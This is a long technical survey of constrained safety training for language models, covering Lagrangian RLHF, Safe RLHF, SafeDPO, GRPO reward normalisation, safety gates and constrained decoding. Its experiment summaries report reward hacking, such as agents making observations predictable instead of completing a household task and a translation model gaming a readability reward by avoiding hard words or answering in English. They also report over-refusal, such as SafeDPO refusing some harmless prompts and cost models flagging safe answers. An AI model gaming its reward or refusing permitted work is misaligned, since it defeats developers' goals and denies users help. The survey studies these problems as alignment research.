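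Without regularisation, any data distribution that gives every state and action a positive probability is safe if the permitted error is small enough. A similar theorem holds with regularisation towards a reference policy, under some conditions on that policy. But how much error the unregularised guarantee permits depends on the smallest probability in the data distribution. A language model can produce so many responses that some are extraordinarily rare, which makes the required accuracy unattainable.

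If developers fix the permitted error in advance, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. Without regularisation, a distribution is unsafe if some high-regret policy relies on behaviour that the data rarely contain. For regularised optimisation, the paper proves a similar result about the worst possible policy, with a stricter limit on how much of its behaviour the data may contain. If enough bad policies share no behaviour with one another, no distribution is safe, because the data cannot cover all of them well. The paper suggests that harmful answers in many different styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, could have this effect.

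A separate theorem applies to RLHF with a KL penalty. If each prompt has some bad response that the reference policy gives with sufficiently low probability, there is a reward model that predicts human preferences accurately on average but leads to a policy with high regret.

A KL penalty can fail to prevent harmful responses even when the reward model's average error is low. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a harmful style makes up one in a million of the reference policy's responses. A reward model that overrates this style by 1,000 and scores everything else correctly has an average error of only 0.001. If all other responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy uses the harmful style about 99.8% of the time even at β = 50.

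The mean squared error of this reward model is 1, four times the largest variance possible for a true reward between 0 and 1. The model would therefore fail Laidlaw and colleagues' condition on squared error, but developers would have to find the rare style to measure that error. Limiting the learned reward to between 0 and 1 also helps, but only if β is large enough for the exp(R/β) bound to be useful.

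## What Lagrangian training guarantees when it adjusts the weight itself

Choosing a good fixed weight requires knowing the trade-off curve in advance. In Lagrangian training, developers instead set a constraint level, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training to meet it. In theory, this produces the best-performing policy that stays within the limit on average, but language-model training only partly meets the conditions the theory requires.

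### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Let r be the reward for a response and c its cost. The goal is to

maximise F(π) = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ d.

The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a weighted term:

L(π, λ) = F(π) − λ(E[c] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy on L while holding λ fixed, which is ordinary training with r − λc as the reward. The second measures the new policy's average cost and replaces λ with λ + η(E[c] − d), or with zero if that is negative. With a step size η of 0.1, an average cost of 5% against a limit of 1% raises λ by 0.004.

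Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. The constrained optimum π\* has E[c] ≤ d, so L(π\*, λ) is at least F(π\*), and therefore g(λ) is also at least F(π\*). Strong duality means the smallest value of g equals F(π\*). It holds here if the policy can be any probability distribution and at least one policy is strictly feasible, meaning its expected cost is below d by some margin ξ.

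The margin ξ also keeps the optimal multiplier λ\* finite. If π̄ is a strictly feasible policy with this margin, then F(π\*) = g(λ\*) ≥ F(π̄) + λ\*ξ, so λ\* is at most [F(π\*) − F(π̄)]/ξ. An assistant that can refuse any request usually has a strictly feasible policy when d is positive. But if the cost is 0 or 1 and d is zero, no policy can be strictly feasible.

For a fixed λ, the best policy follows the formula for a KL penalty, with r − λc in place of r:

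π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x).

### Why a multiplier does not transfer between prompts

Suppose the reference policy answers unsafely 10% of the time. An unsafe answer earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, while a safe answer scores 0 on both. Let β be 0.5 and d be 1%. The odds of an unsafe answer are its probability divided by that of a safe answer, so the reference odds are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and the target odds are 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. Training must divide the odds by 11:

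exp((1 − λ)/0.5) = 1/11, so λ = 1 + 0.5 × log 11 ≈ 2.2.

If developers reuse this multiplier on prompts where an unsafe answer is worth 2, the odds of an unsafe answer increase by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The policy then answers unsafely 6.9% of the time. The table shows the effect of this and other changes.

| Prompts | Unsafe answers at λ = 2.2 | Multiplier needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
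| Original prompts | 1% | 2.2 |
| Unsafe answer worth 0 | 0.14% | 1.2 |
| Unsafe answer worth 2 | 6.9% | 3.2 |
| Unsafe answer worth 6 | 99.6% | 7.2 |
| Reference policy unsafe 50% of the time | 8.3% | 3.3 |

A multiplier λ learned on one set of prompts therefore does not guarantee the same constraint level on another. When the prompts change, developers have to measure the cost again and let λ readjust.

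A similar problem can arise within one training set, because all the prompts share a single multiplier. Suppose an unsafe answer is worth 6 units of reward on one prompt in 200 and 1 unit on the rest. Training settles at a λ of about 2.5, and the overall failure rate is exactly 1%, but the policy answers unsafely 99% of the time on the high-reward prompts and only 0.5% of the time on the others. Unlike the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described, this does not require negative costs. A limit on the average failure rate allows near-certain failure on some prompts, and at the optimum those are the prompts where failure earns the most reward.

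### When the right multiplier does not determine the policy

Without a KL penalty, even the correct multiplier may not identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

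No weighted combination of rewards makes this policy the only optimal one. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to R0 every second step. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy stays forever in the place with that weight. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same reward.

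Strong duality still holds. The optimal multipliers are both 1, so the Lagrangian is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for every policy, which equals the fraction of time the required policy spends in R0. Solving the dual problem therefore gives the correct value but doesn't identify a policy that achieves it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties between policies to be common, because a weighted objective always has a deterministic optimal policy, while constrained problems often require a random one.

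Their fix gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and trains it to act for many values of them. The system keeps updating the multipliers during deployment, so if the agent has spent too little time in R1, λ₁ rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the long-run averages meet every constraint with probability one, and that the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far any single step's reward can be from its required average. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

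The guarantee applies to one continuous run, not to the policy at any particular moment. A chatbot built this way could alternate between being too cautious and too permissive, and it would need an accurate measure of harm while in use.

The difficulty disappears when only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, and a KL penalty ensures this. If the penalty's coefficient β is small, however, the policies are nearly tied. In the example with a 1% limit, setting λ too low by 0.01 raises the failure rate only to 1.02% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.001, which some developers use, the same error multiplies the odds of failure by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the failure rate rises to 99.6%.

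### Safe RLHF as the starting point

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, each with new annotations and new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and a stricter −3 in the other two.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. These improvements combine the effects of the multiplier, the new data and the attack prompts.

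A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. The researchers tried seven fixed weights, between 0.01 and 100, on the cost term. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier. As in the classifier experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked as well.

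The training code updates the multiplier λ differently from the textbook method, and this affects the guarantee. At each update, the logarithm of λ changes by αλ times the constraint violation, where α is a learning rate. This keeps λ positive, but λ recovers slowly once it becomes small. With the first round's α of 0.01 and a constant violation of 1, λ would need about 9,900 updates to rise from 0.01 to 1. The plotted run for that round lasted about 300 steps.

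The published equations also subtract the KL penalty from the reward and add it to the cost, so for a given λ the policy maximises r − λc with a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ) instead of β. A unit of cost can therefore reduce a response's relative probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β), however large λ becomes. In the example with β = 0.5, the failure rate could never fall below about 1.5%, so it would never meet the 1% limit and λ would rise indefinitely. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1 and costs that spanned many units, so this floor was probably not a problem for them.

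They also chose the final model by comparing checkpoints from different training steps, rather than simply training until the multiplier settled, because long training exploits errors in the reward and cost models. They compared the checkpoints using human ratings on a small test set and separate scoring models. The evidence for the final model's safety therefore comes from evaluation, which HC-RLHF turns into a formal test on reserved data.

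### The average policy and the last one

Policy and multiplier updates can chase each other. While the policy is unsafe, the multiplier rises, and it may be far too high by the time the policy responds. The policy then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and the cycle repeats. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a simple game in which one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, then

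(x + αy)² + (y − αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²),

so the pair moves further from the solution at every step. With α = 0.1, it is about 145 times further away after 1,000 steps.

Standard theorems avoid this problem because their guarantees apply to the average of all the policies visited in training, given suitable step sizes. To use that average, developers would have to store every version of the model and choose one at random for each response. Averaging the models' parameters is not equivalent, because a network's outputs are not linear in its parameters. Developers normally release a single late checkpoint, which may come from an unsafe part of the cycle.

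Li and colleagues prove a result about the last policy. Each iteration of their optimistic method first computes a trial policy and a trial multiplier, then updates the actual policy using the trial multiplier and the actual multiplier using the trial policy. Anticipating the other side's next move damps the cycle. The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least some positive p_min. With suitable step sizes,

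KL(π\* ‖ π_t) + (λ\* − λ_t)² ≤ K · ρ^(t−1),

where K is a constant, t counts iterations and ρ is below 1. The last policy therefore approaches the constrained optimum at a steady rate.

A neural network policy approaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. The bound gains a term of up to 2/(1 − ρ) times the error from one inexact update, which is 2,000 times that error if ρ is 0.999. Even a policy close to the optimum can fail noticeably more often. If the optimum fails exactly 1% of the time, a policy with KL(π\* ‖ π_t) of 0.01 nats can fail 3.1% of the time.

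The assumption about p_min makes some of the constants very large. Li and colleagues bound the optimal multiplier by (2/ξ)(R_max + β log(1/p_min)), where R_max limits the size of the rewards. For a 500-token response in which each token can have a probability as low as one in a million, the bound is about 138,000 when R_max = 1, β = 0.1 and ξ = 0.01. The theorem describes how an ideal version of the method behaves, but developers can't get a useful number of training steps or a failure rate from it.

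The paper's example has two possible answers, a limit of 30% on one of them, β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6. The optimistic method converges, but the plain one does not. A linear approximation suggests that the plain method, with simultaneous updates, would also converge in this example if the multiplier's step size were below β/[p(1 − p)], or about 0.24, where p is the 30% limit. Reducing this step size is therefore another remedy, although it prolongs violations early in training.

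The language-model experiment also deliberately used large steps. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and the multiplier's was 0.5 instead of 0.01 to 0.04. With these settings, the optimistic method met the safety constraint and plain training was less safe. This shows that the optimistic method tolerates aggressive settings better, but not that it outperforms well-tuned Safe RLHF. The implementation applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier. The same kind of learned models supplied both the training signal and the evaluation scores.

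### What the cost model misses

Even perfect convergence guarantees only that the cost model's average score is within the limit. Suppose that in the example with a 10% unsafe reference policy, the cost model misses one unsafe answer in a hundred and scores it 0. The missed answers make up 0.1% of the reference policy's responses and still earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the optimum has a measured failure rate of 1% and a true rate of about 1.8%. At β = 0.1, the measured rate is still 1%, but the true rate is about 96%, because the KL penalty is too weak to keep the missed answers from becoming most of the policy's responses.

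*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a milder version of this problem. A model the team trained with Safe RLHF appeared far better than the alternatives when scored with reward and cost models very similar to those used in its training, but the advantage disappeared when independent models and GPT-based judges evaluated it.

The same scores show safety compensation. The Safe RLHF model had a better average safety score (11.8) than a model trained with SafeDPO, the researchers' own method (7.7), but a smaller share of its responses counted as safe (91.25% against 96%).

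Cost models can also be too strict. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled responses. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies of 84.5% to 95.6% for their cost models. Differences in model version or decision threshold might explain the gap. These errors mainly reduce helpfulness, because training penalises harmless answers.

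Pandit and colleagues attribute the strictness partly to how the cost model is trained. Training compares pairs of responses and pushes up the cost of the more harmful one, even if both are safe. With several responses per prompt, the comparisons outnumber the safety labels. In a small example with five responses, a response labelled safe ends up with a positive cost, which marks it as unsafe.

### A fixed penalty on violations

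Certifiable Safe RLHF replaces the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, and the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty on violations. It maximises

E[r] − λ · max(0, E[c] − d).

This is a rectified penalty, the kind that worked in the cosine–sine problem. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the theorem guarantees that the optimal policy under this penalty has an expected cost of at most d + ε and at least as much reward as the constrained optimum.

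The cost guarantee needs a correction because its proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative reward, which the theorem does not require. For example, if R_max is 1, d is 0 and ε is 0.1, then λ = 10. A safe policy with a reward of −1 scores −1, while a policy with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The second policy scores higher, although its cost exceeds the guaranteed limit of 0.1. Doubling the required λ to 2R_max/ε repairs the proof.

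The theorem also omits the KL penalty that Pandit and colleagues use in training. With that penalty included, the violation is at most 1/λ times the difference between the best unconstrained and best constrained values of F. This bound is often loose. If rewards range from −10 to 10, the corrected theorem at λ = 30 allows a violation of up to 0.67 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

The case for a fixed penalty is stronger than this bound suggests. When optimisation covers all possible distributions, the exact-penalty condition holds for any λ at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier, so developers don't have to find the right value as they would with an ordinary multiplier. In the example with a multiplier of 2.2, a rectified penalty of 30 gives a failure rate of exactly 1%. If unsafe answers become worth 2 and developers train again with the same penalty, the rate is still 1%, because 30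 also exceeds the new multiplier of 3.2.

However, large penalties are harder to optimise. This one switches on when the measured cost exceeds the limit and off otherwise. To hold the failure rate at 1% in the example, a penalty of 30 has to be active in about 7% of updates (2.2/30). Errors in measuring the average cost can switch it on or off at the wrong time.

In the experiments, a penalty of 30 brought every plotted response within the safety threshold but made many responses much less helpful. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many jailbreak responses unsafe. To separate the effects of the penalty and the cost model, the researchers trained all four combinations, and human evaluators judged the responses:

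| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The better cost model alone helped more than the new penalty alone, and using both helped most. The researchers took the prompts from their own collection, which also supplied the classifier's training data, so the advantage may be smaller on other prompts. The theorem limits only the classifier's average score at an exact optimum, so it is consistent with the 6.4% of responses that evaluators did not judge safe.

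### SafeDPO and the exclusion of unsafe responses

SafeDPO aims for a stronger guarantee, that every response to every prompt is safe. Kim and colleagues show that the optimal policy under this constraint gives unsafe responses zero probability and safe ones a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). They assume only that the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least some δ > 0 on every prompt, which is reasonable if the model can refuse.

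Their proof also gives a useful result for finite multipliers. If an unsafe response costs 1 and all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the optimal policy's failure rate is at most ε on every prompt when

λ ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε).

With a reward range of 1, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this gives 2.2, as before, and a range of 6 gives 7.2. Developers who know the widest reward range and the smallest safe share can therefore set λ for the worst prompt instead of the average one, although no finite λ makes the failure rate exactly zero.

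SafeDPO avoids this by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps their labels. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. Kim and colleagues prove that training on these pairs has the same objective as training on preferences that always rank safe responses above unsafe ones. An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart without changing the ideal optimum.

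The equivalence holds for the full distribution of pairs with correct safety labels. The training set has about 27,000 pairs, so most possible unsafe responses never appear in it. The DPO loss depends on the gap between two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference policy. Training can widen this gap while making both responses less likely, and the probability they lose can go to unsafe responses outside the data. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so finite training never reaches the optimum where the unsafe probability is zero.

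The measured results also fall short of zero unsafe responses. The learned cost model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's responses safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe. Human annotators, who judged two responses to each of 100 questions, rated 94.3% safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF. With only 200 responses per method, that difference is too small to rank them. But SafeDPO is much simpler to train because it needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier.

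XSTest is a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A GPT-5.1 judge rated all of SafeDPO's responses to the 200 harmful prompts as safe, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF.

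## How reward normalisation and gating change the weight in effect

Lagrangian training works only if a larger multiplier λ pushes the model harder towards safety. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, can prevent that because it rescales the scores for every prompt. Developers can avoid the problem by rescaling reward and cost separately, or by using a gate, which rewards performance only when an answer passes a safety threshold.

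### How GRPO rescales a weight

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. Answer i then receives the advantage

A_i = (S_i − mean of S) / σ_S,

where S_i is its score and σ_S is the standard deviation, or spread, of the group's scores. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The simplest way to include safety is to score each answer as S = r − λc. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that the advantage is then

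A_i = (σ_r/σ_S) · Z_r − λ(σ_c/σ_S) · Z_c,

where Z_r and Z_c are the answer's reward and cost after subtracting each one's group average and dividing by its own spread, σ_r or σ_c. Each stated weight is therefore multiplied by the spread of its component.

Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, so the standard deviation of the reward, σ_r, is 0.5. One of the correct answers breaks a safety rule and has a cost of 1, while the others have a cost of 0, so the standard deviation of the cost, σ_c, is about 0.24. If λ = 1, the stated weights are equal, but the cost has about 0.48 times the influence of the reward (0.24/0.5).

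Influence here means the effect of a typical difference between answers. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that dividing by a single spread preserves the relative weights of the raw rewards, so the trade-off per unit is unchanged. One violation still cancels the reward for one correct answer, so the correct but unsafe answer gets an advantage of −0.88, the same as an incorrect safe one.

The exchange rate changes between prompts because each group has its own σ_S. If all 16 answers earn the same reward and one violates the rule, λ multiplies both the score differences and their spread, so it cancels and any positive λ gives the same advantages. With "safety plus w times P", w cancels in the same way when all the answers are equally safe, so performance determines the whole update, however small w is.

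*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Agents earned 10 points for completing a simulated household task, plus a bonus when their predictions of what they would observe next improved. At a weight of 0.1, the bonuses in an episode added up to between −0.1 and 0.1, so by the wB bound an exact optimum could lose at most 0.2 points of task reward. But when every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the remaining differences in reward, and GRPO magnified them. The agents learned to make their observations predictable instead of doing the task. Their final success rates were 1% or less at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

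The wB bound still holds for the summed objective, but GRPO with this division does not follow that objective's gradient, so a small stated weight is not evidence that the added term has a small effect.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports the same cancellation in training a vision-language model to decline harmful requests. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the estimated probability of harm, so the penalty only multiplied existing score differences by 1 + λ, and normalisation divided that factor out. The multiplier λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without improving safety. Averaged over three runs each, the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of held-out attacks, compared with 8.9% when trained with no limit on harm.

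### Groups without a safety signal

If no answer in a group breaks the rule, the cost is the same for all of them and contributes nothing to the advantages. The same is true if every answer breaks it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

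where p is the probability of a safe answer. With 16 answers, about 15% of groups are mixed if 1% of answers are unsafe, but only about 16 groups in a million are if one answer in a million is unsafe. No weight can make up for a violation that training never samples.

Groups in which every answer is unsafe are common on difficult prompts. In experiments with harmful prompts, the researchers found that half of all eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. They added training on safe reference answers, so the model has a good example to learn from even when its own samples contain none. On one collection of harmful requests, Qwen3-4B responded harmfully 32.6% of the time after ordinary GRPO and 3.2% of the time after the full method. The full method also changed the rewards and the KL penalty, so the reference answers may account for only part of the difference.

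### Normalising each component first

The usual remedy is to centre the reward and the cost and divide each by its own spread before applying the weights:

A_i = Z_r − λZ_c.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ordinary GRPO, with very large groups and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations about 0.71.

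The MO-GRPO paper tests its method on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to raise its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and in one example it answered in English. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred that model to the original in 35.6% of comparisons, and preferred the model trained with MO-GRPO to the original in 68.8%.

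MO-GRPO gives every component equal weight. It also cancels any weight that developers build into a reward beforehand, because multiplying a reward by 10 also multiplies its spread by 10. Developers who want safety to count for more must therefore apply the weight after normalisation.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group, applies the weights and adds the results, then normalises the total across the whole batch of prompts. The last step keeps the size of updates stable when developers add more rewards. Because it divides every advantage by the same number, it does not change the ratio between components. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to call software tools with each method. Accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

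A simpler option is to subtract the group average without dividing, which preserves the exchange rate per unit on every prompt. This worked in Wang's experiment, but in the tool-calling test the model trained this way gave no correctly formatted answers. The correctness reward there ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness probably dominated. Without normalisation, developers have to choose the scales of the rewards themselves.

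Han compared these options for safety training, after correcting the safety scorer against another model's labels. With the same limit on harm, the rate of harmful answers was 4.8% with separate normalisation and 6.1% without division, averaged over three runs. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch gave 7.5% in a single run, only slightly below the 8.3% without a limit.

Separate normalisation restores the stated ratio between typical differences in the two rewards, but it changes how much one violation counts against one correct answer. In the 16-answer example with λ = 1, a violation now outweighs a correct answer by about 2.1 to 1, and the unsafe answer's advantage falls from −0.88 to −2.87. If half the answers had broken the rule, the two would have counted equally. Rare violations receive heavier penalties, which may suit a safety rule, but so do false alarms from the safety scorer.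 *TRiMS* (2026) reports that when only one answer in a group differs, dividing by the small spread makes training unstable, and it uses the spread of the whole batch instead.

### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues combine separate normalisation with adaptive multipliers. Their sensitivity theorem describes what happens without it. Let N_r and N_c be the contributions of reward and cost to the update before division, so that the update is g = (N_r − λN_c)/σ_S. In the version of the result where λ can vary freely, the effect of a small increase in λ is

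dg/dλ = −N_c/σ_S + g · Cov(S, c)/σ_S².

The first term is the intended extra push against the cost. The second rescales the whole update, including the reward and any other constraints, because λ also affects σ_S.

In the 16-answer example, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the unsafe answer's advantage from −0.88 to −3.79, close to the minimum of −3.87 for a group of 16. It also shrinks the gap between correct and incorrect safe answers from 2.02 to 0.43, so the model learns much less about correctness. With separate normalisation, that gap stays at 2 for any λ. Girgis and colleagues also make the weights on reward and costs sum to one. Raising one weight therefore still lowers the others, but the spread of the scores no longer affects the ratios between them.

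They first tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. When they summed the rewards before normalising, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training, although the multipliers were small. When they normalised each reward separately, the rates rose towards the limits and training was more stable across five runs. In another test with fixed weights and summed rewards, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated visits to lava, but the agent reached its goal less often than with separate normalisation. The distortion can therefore make a system either less safe or more cautious than developers intended.

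The other experiments involved planning routes for a car and solving school mathematics problems. In the driving task, the constraints were to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. In the mathematics task, the model earned its main reward for short answers, and correctness was a constraint. The table shows the results on test data.

| Constraint | Target | Summed, then normalised | Normalised separately |
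|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area, real scenes | 99% | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Drivable area, synthetic scenes | 99% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| Correctness, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Correctness, 3-billion-parameter model | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Correctness, 7-billion-parameter model | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Separate normalisation came closer to the target every time but never reached it. The mathematics models had met their targets on the training problems, so their remaining gap comes from the change of data. In the driving run with summed rewards, the multiplier for the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum while compliance stayed below target, much as in Han's experiment.

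On the mathematics problems, GDPO reached only 76.8% correctness with the 7-billion-parameter model. Like Constrained GRPO, it normalises each reward separately, but it uses fixed weights, so the adaptive multipliers in Constrained GRPO probably account for much of the difference. A Lagrangian version of an older algorithm that doesn't normalise by group reached 89.1%, slightly more than Constrained GRPO. It also scored higher overall on the synthetic driving scenes, 0.536 against 0.516. Separate normalisation therefore seems mainly to repair a problem that GRPO introduces.

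Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. That objective uses the same λ for every prompt, but separate normalisation multiplies λ by σ_r/σ_c, which varies between groups. The limit on average cost can still hold, because λ still adjusts to the measured cost. If training settles with λ above zero and below any cap, the measured cost equals the limit. But the theorem that the resulting policy performs best among those within the limit no longer applies.

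### What a gate removes from the trade-off

Changing a reward's weight can have little effect even when each reward is normalised separately. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to obtain. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points.

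They then made the easier reward conditional on the harder one, so a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect than before.

A safety gate gives an answer its performance score P if its safety score is at least a threshold t, and zero otherwise. If P is never negative, no gain in performance can compensate for failing the threshold, even if P has no upper limit. This still holds after GRPO's division, which changes the size of advantages but not the order of the answers. An answer that fails the gate has the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive.

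The evidence from mathematics transfers only partly to safety. Liu and colleagues placed the gate on the easier objective, but a model can often pass a safety gate by refusing. It then has to find an answer that is both safe and helpful. If all the answers in a group fail the gate, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

In the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained one model directly on the benchmark's overall score, which is zero after any serious violation. The model's score on real scenes fell from 0.651 before training to 0.612, while Constrained GRPO scored 0.774. They attribute the poor result to losing the learning signal whenever an answer violates a rule.

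A gate does not by itself guarantee a low failure rate. Suppose the reference policy is unsafe 10% of the time and training uses a KL penalty with β = 0.5. If every safe answer gets a reward of 1 and every unsafe one gets 0, the optimal policy is unsafe 1.5% of the time. If the only safe answer is a refusal with a reward of 0.1, the rate is 8.3%, because the gate removes the reward for unsafe answers but adds no penalty. An agent whose actions have uncertain results can also increase its expected reward by taking risks. A plan that succeeds safely half the time, and gets a reward of 1 when it does, has an expected reward of 0.5, compared with a certain 0.1 from a safe plan.

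OpenAI uses a softer gate, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The reward, used in training GPT-5, is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation has a safety score of zero, so its reward is zero. For borderline answers, greater helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5. In a controlled comparison, the new approach was safer than refusal training on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. It also changed the example answers used earlier in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

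### When the safety score is wrong

Meta used an earlier kind of gate in *Llama 2* (2023) to switch between two reward models. An answer's reward was its safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe answers, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was its helpfulness score. Meta rescaled the reward after this switch.

This switch did not remove every trade-off. On an untagged prompt, an answer that failed the safety threshold with a score of 0.14 earned a reward of 0.14, while a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earned 0.05. Giving every failing answer a reward below the lowest possible helpfulness score would have prevented this.

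The accuracy of the safety score matters more. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 11% of the answers it flagged were safe, and it missed 45% of the unsafe answers. Tagged prompts always used the safety score, so the missed answers mattered mainly on untagged prompts, where they earned their full helpfulness reward.

Suppose a gate with the same recall applies to a reference policy that is unsafe 10% of the time. Unsafe answers that pass the gate make up 4.5% of its responses. If these earn a reward of 1, safe answers earn 0.5 and caught answers earn 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives unsafe answers about 88% of the time, and nearly all of them pass the gate. A weighted penalty on the safety score would at least lower the reward of answers just above the threshold, but a gate treats them the same as answers with perfect scores.

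## Constrained decoding with penalties, hard masks and tracked safety budgets

Developers can also improve safety without further training by controlling how a model's probabilities become text. At each step, a decoder can lower the scores of unwanted tokens, forbid some tokens, or track the total harm in a response and keep it within a budget. These designs differ in whether a large enough reward can override the safety rule.

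### Additive scores

With a penalty for cost, the guided-decoding score of a candidate token is

log π_ref(token | text so far) + w(r − λc),

where r and c are the reward and cost of the text with that token added. Sampling according to these scores multiplies the token's original probability by exp(w(r − λc)) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose w = 1, λ = 10 and a harmful token has a cost of 1. The penalty alone divides the token's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But if the token's reward is also 12 units higher than that of the harmless alternatives, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If rewards have no upper limit, no finite λ guarantees that a harmful token's odds will fall. If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting λ to R + 10 divides the odds by at least 22,000.

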